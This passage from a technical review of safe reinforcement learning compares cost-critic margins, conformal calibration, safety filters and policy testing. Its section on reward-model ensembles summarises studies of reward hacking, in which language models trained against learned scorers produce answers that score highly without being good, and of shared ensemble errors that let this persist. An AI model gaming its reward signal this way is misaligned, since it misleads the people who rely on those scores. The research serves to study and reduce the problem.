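| 0.5 | 65% | 91% | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 71% | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 52% | 57% | 24 |

Critics trained on the same data with the same architecture probably belong in the lower rows. The table also assumes a policy fixed in advance, but training selects policies partly because their padded cost is low. So k = 0.5 cannot be a 95% bound in any of these cases. In CAL, it works as a tuned setting that makes the policy more cautious, alongside a second penalty and a steady supply of new data.

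### Raising the estimate near past violations

A margin can also come from a record of what went wrong. The method of Gao and colleagues, MICE, stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It then adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

extra cost = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ).

The sum runs over the ten nearest stored states, l is the distance to each, and ξ is 0.001. A stored state at distance 0 adds 1 to the sum, while one at distance 0.1 adds 0.09. The program rescales the result and multiplies it by a weight that rises when the critic predicts lower costs than the sampled runs had and falls when it predicts higher ones. Unlike a margin based on disagreement between critics, this margin responds to an error that all critics would share, once the agent has run into it.

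Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In four, a robot navigates around hazards or boundaries, and in the other four it runs under a speed limit. Over six seeds, MICE greatly reduced violations and roughly matched or exceeded the other methods' reward. It had no violations during training on the speed-limit tasks. The gap between predicted and measured cost also moved close to zero.

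They also tried replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, a comparison missing from the CAP and SBSRL experiments. All three constants reduced performance, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. One likely reason is that adding the same number to every estimate does not change which action has the lowest estimated cost. The result supports placing the margin where the danger is, although this method located the danger from remembered violations, not from an uncertainty estimate.

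A memory of past violations cannot be used to detect a hazard the agent has not met. The safety theorem for MICE is also very loose, because its bound on how far the next policy can exceed the cost limit d contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues also use measured costs to correct the estimate, but they do it by adjusting how the ensemble's predictions are averaged. Their program drops some of the highest or lowest predictions before averaging, and changes how many it drops according to the gap between predicted and measured costs. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, the version built on soft actor-critic earned a reward of 2,954 at a cost of 77.9, under a limit of 81.9, while the best of five methods that train only on fresh data earned a reward of 2,186. Both corrections need a test run of the current policy, so they can detect an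 understated cost only after the policy has incurred at least part of it.

### Reducing excess caution

A larger margin often reduces reward, so recent work tries to place it more precisely. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, in which each critic predicts a range of possible total costs instead of one average. COX-Q pools the predictions of all critics and can drop the lowest before computing the training target, which counters understatement. During exploration, it instead subtracts the critics' disagreement from the predicted cost so that the agent tries uncertain actions. A separate rule shortens these exploratory steps when, based on the average prediction, they would exceed the cost limit. Li and colleagues note that this rule assumes accurate cost estimates and does not control costs effectively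 when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

On four running robots, COX-Q earned high rewards, with test costs close to zero and training costs within the limit of 5 violations per 1,000 steps. On five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, it matched or exceeded the other methods' rewards, and its costs eventually settled below the limit. Costs are rare in these tasks, however, so its critics had few examples to learn from. Early in training they understated the cost, and the agent violated the constraint. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, the main obstacle is understated costs rather than the exploration rule.

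They also trained agents to drive in simulated traffic, where a collision costs 10 and the cost limit is 0.01. They set the limit this low to push costs as low as possible and did not expect any agent to meet it during training. The table gives collisions in 2,000 test runs for each scenario, and total timeouts and training events across all three scenarios. TQC-ORAC uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q but does not limit the cost of exploration.

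| Method | Overtaking collisions | Intersection collisions | T-junction collisions | Timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 33 | 55 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 19 | 3,958 |
| TQC-ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had about half as many test collisions as CAL and almost never stopped making progress, but CAL had fewer unsafe events during training. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance. Even COX-Q collided in 5% of the overtaking runs, partly because other cars changed lanes without warning.

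Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, use one critic instead of an ensemble. Their method, USC, estimates uncertainty from how the critic's weights respond to the data. If g lists how much the prediction for an action changes when each weight changes slightly, the uncertainty is

u = gᵀ ( Σ g_i g_iᵀ + δI )⁻¹ g,

where the sum runs over a batch of training samples and δ is a small constant. When 100 samples depend on the weights in the same way as the new action, u is about 0.01. If no sample does, u is the squared length of g divided by δ, which can be very large. USC trains the critic to be more cautious where u or the predicted cost is high, and less so elsewhere.

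Earlier conservative critics raise their cost estimates almost everywhere, which can stop an agent from completing its task. In the table, Bethell and colleagues compare such a critic with USC over ten test runs per task.

| Task | Cost limit | Cost, conservative critic | Cost, USC | Reward, conservative critic | Reward, USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 27.0 | 20.3 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
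| CarButton1 | 5 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 2.98 | 2.45 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 5.4 |

USC completed every run of the five goal and button tasks, while the conservative critic failed 30% of runs on CarButton1 and 20% on CarButton2. But USC exceeded the cost limit on four of the six tasks, and its cost on CarGoal2 was about four times the limit. Costs vary widely between runs, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of them. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations, which on CarButton1 is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism.

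Two parts of USC could produce understated costs. When a proposed action looks too risky, the agent samples nearby alternatives and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, which favours actions whose costs are understated. USC also creates artificial training data in uncertain regions by averaging the costs of neighbouring samples. This lowers the uncertainty estimate without adding measurements, so a small hazard between two safe samples could have both a low predicted cost and a low uncertainty.

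### Whether the margin itself is too small

These studies give strong evidence that critics without a margin often understate costs, and good evidence that padding or correcting the estimates reduces the understatement. The table shows how thoroughly each study tested the corrected estimate.

| Study | Comparison with the true cost | Finding for the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Padded cost and 100 test episodes, two tasks | Too high on Hopper; not too high early on PointButton2 |
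| Gao and colleagues | Corrected cost and 1,000 test episodes | Average error close to zero |
| Li and colleagues | Critic outputs and recorded test runs | Too low early in training, then close to correct |
| Bethell and colleagues | Map of predicted costs and true hazards, one task | Sharper hazard boundaries; no test of a margin's coverage |

The PointButton2 result comes closest to showing a margin that is too small for the policies training produces. Wu and colleagues attribute it to rare costs, which make the critics hard to train. If all six critics were trained on few collisions, their cost predictions may all be low and close together. But the critics might have understated the cost of any policy on that task, so the result does not show that optimization steered the policy toward their errors.

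None of these studies makes the comparison needed to separate the two explanations. Researchers would train several agents, record the padded cost of each selected policy, and measure how often its true cost is higher. They would do the same for policies with similar padded costs that training did not select. If the true cost exceeded the padded cost more often for the selected policies, and their spreads were smaller relative to their errors, optimization would be exploiting the margin. Testing only random policies would not be enough, because Thind and colleagues show that coverage on random inputs can be lost at an optimized decision.

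An average gap can hide failures, just as average coverage can. If the padded cost is 3 too high in three quarters of states and 5 too low in the rest, it is still 1 too high on average. That may be enough for a limit on the average cost from those states, but the quarter of states with understated costs is a serious problem for an agent that checks each action before taking it.

The test also needs many episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 2, and an average over 1,000 has a standard error of 0.6. Both exceed the margin, which is only 0.5 when k = 0.5 and the spread is 1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that noise in such a reference measurement is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Its remedy is two independent measurements. A researcher could split the test episodes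 into two halves, measure the critic's error against each half, and multiply the two errors. Averaged over many policies, this product estimates the true squared error, because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other.

Checking the critic's estimates against each other takes less effort than running test episodes but cannot replace them. The theorem in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* includes a term for how far the padded estimate falls below the sum of the next step's cost and the padded estimate after that step. Suppose the true future cost is 12 now and 11 after a step that costs 1, while the padded estimates are 9 and 8. The term is zero because 1 + 8 = 9, even though both estimates are 3 too low.

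### Reward-model ensembles

A similar problem occurs in language-model training, where researchers can measure the true value of what the optimizer selects. A reward model is a network that scores answers in place of human judgement. Training a language model against it can produce answers that score highly but aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. An overstated reward has the same effect as an understated cost in safe reinforcement learning.

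Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, which let them score every selected answer. They trained ensembles of five smaller models to imitate the large one, and compared optimizing the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, and its average minus a penalty for the scores' variance. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement.

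When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance prevented overoptimization. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. When reinforcement learning changed the language model itself, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, which reduced quality.

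Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one ensemble member does not overstate the reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports cases where that condition fails. Ensembles again beat single reward models, but some forms of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members started from separately pretrained language models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed of their final training. The cost critics in CAL differ only in their starting weights.

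A penalty for disagreement cannot remove an error that all the critics share, because a shared error doesn't change the spread of their predictions. If every critic's prediction drops by 3, the padded cost drops by 3 whether k is 0.5 or 10. Training against the padded cost also steers the policy away from actions on which the critics disagree, so the understated costs that still attract it are those on which they agree.

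*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reward models. It proves that ensembles of unbiased models reduce reward hacking, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base can "herd toward the same flawed preferences".*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* limits how much the average score can overstate the quality of the best-scoring answer among K. If the judges' errors are normally distributed with mean 0, the expected overstatement is at most

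√( 2 v ln K ),

where v is the variance of their average error, which follows the same formula as for networks with correlated errors. For a thousand answers and five judges whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 1.7 if the errors are uncorrelated and 3.6 if their correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would lower it only to 3.5.

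## Making the margin hold for the chosen policy

Searching over more policies turns up larger errors, but the worst error grows slowly with the number of candidates. One remedy is therefore to raise κ until the margin covers every candidate at once.

### A larger multiplier

The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed failure probability among the candidates. In the earlier example with a thousand candidates, keeping the total failure probability at 5% raises κ from 1.645 to 3.89, provided that the errors are normally distributed and the spread is correct. A million candidates would require a κ of 5.33. The errors do not have to be independent, because the chance that at least one margin fails never exceeds the sum of the separate chances.

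The result depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution because it concerns errors too rare to appear in most data sets. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation of the errors, the same guarantee requires a κ of 141.

A larger multiplier also does little about errors that the networks share. When five critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average is typically off by 3.4 times the spread, so a κ of 3.89 gives too small a margin for about one policy in eight, instead of one in 20,000. This failure rate applies to policies fixed before any optimizer has searched for ones whose margin is too small.

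Gradient-based training searches a continuous range of policies, so there is no finite number of candidates to correct for. A designer could choose a grid of policies from that range and correct for the number of grid points, but would then need a limit on how much the prediction error can change between grid points. Finding that limit requires the same kind of knowledge about the true environment as a certified error bound.

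### Recalibrating the predictions

If the spread is the wrong size, measured errors can correct it. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives a simple method for models that predict a whole probability distribution. The method runs the model on held-out examples and records the probability the model gave, in each case, to outcomes no larger than the observed one. In a calibrated model, 95% of these probabilities are at most 0.95. If only 80% are, the method relabels the model's 95% limit as an 80% limit.

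The program repeats this at every level and fits a non-decreasing curve to the results. It then uses the curve to find the model limit that the true outcome stays below 95% of the time. If that is the model's 99.9% limit, and the model predicts normal distributions, κ rises from 1.645 to 3.09.

Recalibration reduced the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network on all eight standard data sets, each time to below that of a five-network ensemble. Kuleshov and colleagues also tested recalibration on an agent that orders a perishable grocery item. The agent earned $61,690 per store with the recalibrated forecasts and $60,894 with an ensemble. They did not report the result for the same network without recalibration, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

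The grocery task is also unusually easy in one respect, because the agent's orders did not change how much customers wanted to buy, so a new ordering policy left the forecasting problem the same. A robot's new policy changes what the robot has to predict, which violates Kuleshov and colleagues' requirement that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the new ones.

### Conformal prediction

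Recalibration becomes accurate as data accumulate, whereas conformal prediction gives an exact guarantee from a limited sample. Suppose a designer measures the true costs of 99 policies, subtracts the predicted cost from each, and sorts the 99 errors. The 95th smallest error becomes the margin. If a hundredth policy is exchangeable with the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the margin covers it with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with m errors and an allowed failure probability α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

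k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.

This works for any model and any error distribution. If every network understates the cost by 2.5, the measured errors include that 2.5, which the ensemble spread leaves out. To set κ instead of a fixed margin, the designer divides each error by the spread before sorting.

Covering many candidates takes much more data, because k cannot exceed m. A 95% margin for one candidate requires at least 19 measured errors. Splitting the 5% allowance equally among 1,000 candidates leaves 0.005% for each, which requires at least 19,999.

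Even with more data, an optimized policy would not be exchangeable with the calibration policies. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain that conformal intervals are valid for any policy fixed in advance, but that using them to select a policy makes the policy depend on the calibration data, so their coverage guarantee no longer holds. The selection favours policies whose risk is underestimated in the data.

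A new policy can invalidate the margin even if the agent does not search for errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated on one policy's runs is valid only for that policy, because the next policy produces different runs. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues simulated a car driving near a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. The program predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps the car outside a tube around that prediction. The tube should contain the real path 90% of the time. After every 1,000 runs, the program recalibrates the tube's radius and plans a new route.

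The tube's first radius was very large, so the car stayed far away and the pedestrian hardly reacted. Recalibration narrowed the tube and let the car come closer, which made the pedestrian step out of it. Coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stopped changing.

To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a term for the change in policy:

new radius = calibrated radius + β × largest change in the car's control input.

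Here β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's velocity. If the calibrated radius is 0.5 metres, β is 2 and the car's velocity changes by at most 0.1 metres per second, the new radius is 0.7 metres. With this correction, coverage stayed at the 90% target. However, the proof calculates β from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian, so it again assumes a known limit on how the real environment behaves. The correction also matters less when other agents hardly react. In a second simulation, with drones trained to avoid one another, coverage did not collapse without the correction.

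### Coverage at the decisions an optimizer returns

In the earlier illustration of Thind and colleagues' construction, the robot's model ignored ice, but the failure occurs even without that bias. Suppose the true cost is still v + u, where v is speed and u is the amount of ice, but the model now predicts v + 0.5 to include the average effect of ice. Its errors, u − 0.5, average zero. With plenty of calibration data, the conformal margin for 90% coverage is close to 0.4, so under a cost limit of 1 the robot still accepts any plan with speed up to 0.1, however icy the route.

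If the reward favours icy shortcuts in half of the robot's tasks, half of its plans violate the limit. Thind and colleagues vary that share to prove that the selected risk can be anything from 0% to 100% while coverage at random inputs stays exactly as intended. More calibration data only brings the margin closer to 0.4.

They then measured the effect in three engineering systems: a methane reactor that must produce enough benzene, a chemical plant with a minimum product flow, and a water network with a minimum pressure. For each system, an optimizer chose five to eight settings using a learned model of the constraint, and a simulator checked the result. The table shows averages over five runs of 200 optimization problems each.

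| Problem | Random inputs covered by a 90% margin | Violations without a margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 91% | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 91% | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 91% | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin worked as intended on random inputs but barely helped with the decisions the optimizer returned. In 6 of the 15 runs, there were slightly more violations with the margin than without it.

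Thind and colleagues found that coverage fell at the decisions the optimizer returned, and that being near the constraint boundary did not explain the loss. Over 30 runs on the reactor and the plant, coverage of random inputs was at least 89.5%, but at the returned decisions it was below 90% in 26 runs and as low as 17%. Because optimizers tend to end up near the boundary, where a margin might be weak, Thind and colleagues also compared the returned decisions with random points about as close to it. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower at the returned decisions than at these matched points. The studies of cost critics lack this kind of comparison.

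The loss of coverage also disappeared when the optimizer stopped pushing against the constraint. Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled decisions toward a safe point. At the penalty's highest strength, coverage at the returned decisions reached 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

Raising the target coverage from 90% to 99% helped less. On the reactor, when the learned model was a formula, the 99% margin covered all the returned decisions, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than with the 90% margin. When the model was a neural network, the 99% margin covered only 76% to 96% of the returned decisions.

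### Why reweighting fails at the boundary

Statisticians often correct for a change in the data by reweighting. If ice is twice as common under the new policy as in the calibration data, each error measured on ice counts twice. The weight is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an input under the new policy divided by its probability in the calibration data.

If an optimizer always chooses plans whose padded cost equals the limit, all its decisions lie exactly on the boundary. In the ice example, the boundary is the line v = 0.1, which has no area within the square of possible plans, so a random calibration plan lands on it with probability zero. The calibration data therefore contain no plans on this line to give more weight to, and the likelihood ratio does not exist.

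Thind and colleagues prove this for models whose errors have a continuous distribution. The result holds as long as the returned decision has a nonzero probability of lying on the boundary.

### Calibrating on returned decisions

Thind and colleagues' solution, Selected-Risk Calibration, checks the optimizer's own decisions instead of random inputs:

1. The designer fixes several candidate margins. In the main study, they ranged from a constant to one proportional to a learned estimate of the model's error.
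2. The program scales each candidate until all of them sacrifice the same amount of performance.
3. It solves 300 new optimization problems with each candidate, checks the returned decisions against the true constraint, and picks the candidate with the fewest violations.
4. It locks that margin, solves another 300 problems, and certifies the margin if there are few enough violations.

The study tested 40 margins, aiming for a selected risk of at most 12% and allowing a 5% chance that at least one certificate was wrong. The multiplicity correction divides that 5% equally among the margins, which leaves 0.125% for each. At a true risk of 12%, an average of 36 in 300 decisions would violate the constraint, and the chance of 19 or fewer violations is below 0.125%. The procedure therefore certifies a margin only if it has at most 19 violations.

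With a probability of at least 95%, every certified margin then has a selected risk of 12% or less. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model or the uncertainty estimate is, but it does require that the last 300 problems are new and come from the same distribution as future ones.

The procedure certified 28 of the 40 margins. Thind and colleagues tested 22 of these on 200 further problems each, and the highest violation rate was 5%. They also tested 8 of the rejected margins, which had violation rates of 13% to 20%, so the procedure correctly separated safe margins from unsafe ones.

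Each margin took 1,800 checks of the true constraint: 1,500 to choose among five candidates and 300 to certify the chosen one. If no candidate passes, the user has no margin to deploy. The guarantee also weakens when the problems change. If a tenth of future problems are of a new kind, the selected risk could rise from 12% to as much as 22%.

The checked decisions can also improve the margin. In another experiment, Thind and colleagues fitted a correction partly to errors at returned decisions. At the same loss of performance, its violation rates on the three problems were 7%, 8% and 10%, compared with 33%, 34% and 44% for an existing conformal method that scales its margin by a learned error estimate. On the water network, three other baselines did slightly better than the fitted correction.

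### What the method would need for policies

In reinforcement learning, the closest match is a planner with a fixed learned model, such as the one by Liu and colleagues. Each random start and goal defines an optimization problem, and the planner returns a plan as its decision. Executing the plan shows whether it breaks the constraint. If the planner replanned at every step, the whole run would have to be checked, because later plans change earlier ones.

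Applying the method to trained policies would take far more training and testing. Each optimization problem becomes a full training run on a randomly drawn task, so the procedure would need 1,800 trained policies. One episode is not enough to tell whether a policy's average cost exceeds the limit, so each policy must be run many times. At 100 episodes per policy, the total is 180,000 episodes, many of them with unsafe policies. This is possible in a simulator, but the certificate then applies to the simulator rather than the real system.

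The model and the margin must also stay fixed. An agent that retrains its model after every episode changes the errors the optimizer can find, so the old certificate no longer applies.

### Staying close to a safe policy

Prinster and colleagues keep reweighting usable by limiting how far the new policy can move from a policy known to be safe. Both policies choose actions at random, so the calibration data can include the actions that the new policy takes. The combined policy gives each action a a probability proportional to

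min( π_new(a), β π_safe(a) ),

where β limits the departure. Suppose the safe policy takes an icy shortcut 5% of the time and the new policy takes it 80% of the time. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the combined policy takes the shortcut 11% of the time at β = 0.5, 33% at β = 2 and 80% at β = 16.

To choose β, the program starts from the safe policy and raises β step by step. At each value, it reweights the recorded losses to estimate the combined policy's risk and adds an allowance for a worst-case loss on the next action. It stops before the estimate exceeds the permitted risk α. The proof covers this search, so the guarantee applies to the policy it selects. The expected loss is at most

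α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if the program replaced one calibration sample. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145.

In a simulated molecule design task, more than 80% of the optimized policy's proposals soon became infeasible without this control. With it, the infeasibility rate followed the chosen limit, and moderate limits also gave slightly better designs. The guarantee assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the program approximates them.

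Here one action is a complete proposal, such as a whole sequence, but a robot takes hundreds of actions in a run, and their likelihood ratios multiply. If a new policy is just 10% more likely than the safe one to take each of 100 actions, the whole run is about 14,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the safe one. A few recorded runs could then determine the entire risk estimate. Prinster and colleagues also note that their guarantee controls an average over situations, which is less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

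### A threshold on ensemble disagreement

Many robots stay near their data by avoiding states where an ensemble disagrees. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide how much disagreement to accept. Its safety filter, UNISafe, checks each action a policy proposes and substitutes a backup action if the first could lead to failure. UNISafe works inside a latent world model of the kind Berger and colleagues studied.

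UNISafe uses an ensemble to predict the next latent state, then subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of the combined prediction. The difference is zero when the networks make identical predictions, however noisy those are. The filter treats any transition whose difference exceeds a threshold as a failure to avoid, along with the failures it has learned to recognize from labelled examples.

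To set the threshold, the program finds a high percentile of the disagreement within each held-out run, then takes a high percentile of those values across runs. For example, the designer can require that in 95% of new runs like the held-out ones, the disagreement exceeds the threshold on at most 10% of transitions.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions but does not ensure that the filter catches unfamiliar ones. For example, five identical copies of a network would always make the same predictions, so the threshold on their disagreement would be zero. The filter would accept every transition, familiar or not, and the guarantee would still hold. Seo and colleagues say the guarantee covers one component, not the safety of the whole system, and warn that predictions can be wrong even for transitions classified as familiar.

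UNISafe nevertheless reduced failures. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs per filter.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Learned failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the networks' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

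UNISafe halved the failure rate and increased successes. Using the variance of the networks' mean predictions, the usual ensemble measure, led to slightly fewer failures but left far more runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 Jenga moves on a real robot arm, all of which had previously ended with the tower collapsing, and UNISafe reduced the number of collapses.

The filter's accuracy depended on the threshold. In a simulated driving task where the training data never entered the failure region, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe states was 94%, but it fell to 71% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

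### When the networks agree and are wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case that UNISafe's threshold misses. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Their alternative measures the prediction error directly. After each step, the program compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera image. It keeps a radius around its next prediction and judges an action by the least safe state within that radius. The radius comes from past errors, at a level that the program adjusts by adaptive conformal inference:

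α_next = α_now + λ (α − miss).

α is the target share of misses, λ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the last error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the radius. A hit raises the level by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when there is one miss for every four hits.

In the slippery zone, the measured error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time. In a test on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to tip a tomato into a bin, Cao and Bansal fed the world model outdated images. Their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier method.

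UNISafe also had the opposite problem in an experiment where a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. It had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it often stalled because it repeatedly classified states as unfamiliar and the backup policy could not bring the arm back to familiar ones. A bound on false alarms in recorded runs does not prevent this, because the filter's interventions lead to new states.

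Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With their arm-simulation settings, the limit holds with 95% probability and allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. Those steps could all come at the most dangerous moments. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which Cao and Bansal say the filter's recovery actions can violate. They say the method has no formal safety guarantee and is reactive, because it must observe an error before it can respond.

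### The cost of catching unsafe actions

A designer who has examples of unsafe actions can calibrate a filter to catch them. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) did this in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a movable block. The filter gives each action a risk score and refuses actions that score above a threshold. Mootz and colleagues scored 598 held-out hazards, meaning actions that led to a collision, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new hazard drawn in the same way then scores below the threshold with probability at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

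Any filter can meet this bound by refusing enough actions, so the study measured how many safe actions each filter refused. It compared three ways of using the safety labels. The overlap in the table is the share of safe actions that the program grouped with at least one hazard because their latent states and movements were similar. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse all of these safe actions to catch every recorded hazard.

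| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| The world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| A separate image encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The separate encoder kept information about the block that the other two mostly discarded. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the first accepted 15% of those caused by the block. The bound applies to the average over all hazards, and walls caused enough of them to keep that average near 2% despite the first filter's higher error rate on the block.

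The selection problem also remains, because the calibration hazards came from random actions, whereas a planner proposes actions that score well under its model. A planner that cannot detect the block may keep proposing actions that hit it, and those are the hazards the first filter misses most. Mootz and colleagues' bound does not cover a planner's actions, and they leave that extension for future work. In their planner test, the filter with the separate encoder reduced wall collisions from 37% to 6% of episodes and block collisions from 11% to 1%, without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters roughly halved that number.

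### Testing the finished policy

A test of the finished policy requires neither a model nor an uncertainty estimate. The designer stops training, fixes the policy and runs it in new episodes under the conditions in which it will operate. A policy that violates the constraint in 5% of episodes completes 59 independent episodes without a violation with probability

0.95^59 = 4.8%.

If 59 episodes pass without a violation, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is under 5%. This is the zero-violation case of the calculation that Selected-Risk Calibration uses. Selection cannot bias the result, because the optimizer finished before these episodes took place.

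If no violations occur, the number of episodes needed is roughly 3 divided by the permitted violation rate. A limit of 1% takes 299 episodes, and 0.1% takes 2,995. If one violation occurs, the 5% limit takes 93 episodes instead of 59, provided the designer chose 93 in advance.

These figures are for the share of episodes with a violation. A limit on average cost needs a different test, because a rare episode can have a very high cost. If every episode's cost is between 0 and 100, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most 3.9 above the average measured over 1,000 episodes. A measured average of 6 would therefore support a limit of 10.

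The test can also reject good policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation. Retraining the policy after a failed test and testing it again brings back the selection problem, because the designer may deploy a policy that passed by luck, just as an optimizer may pick a policy because its cost was underestimated. If every retrained policy still violates the constraint in 5% of episodes, each has a 4.8% chance of passing a fresh test, and the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts is 63%.

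The multiplicity correction works here because the designer can count the attempts. For up to 20 attempts, each test gets a failure allowance of 0.25%, so a policy must complete 117 episodes without a violation to pass. If the number of attempts is not known in advance, the designer can allow 2.5% for the first test and halve the allowance for each later one. The first three tests then require 72, 86 and 99 episodes without a violation, and the total chance of approving any policy with a violation rate of 5% or more stays below 5%.

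Every attempt also needs new test episodes. Once the designer uses a failed test to decide what to change, those episodes become training data, and the next policy may pass them because it has adapted to them. An agent that updates its policy after every episode never runs any one policy long enough to test it.
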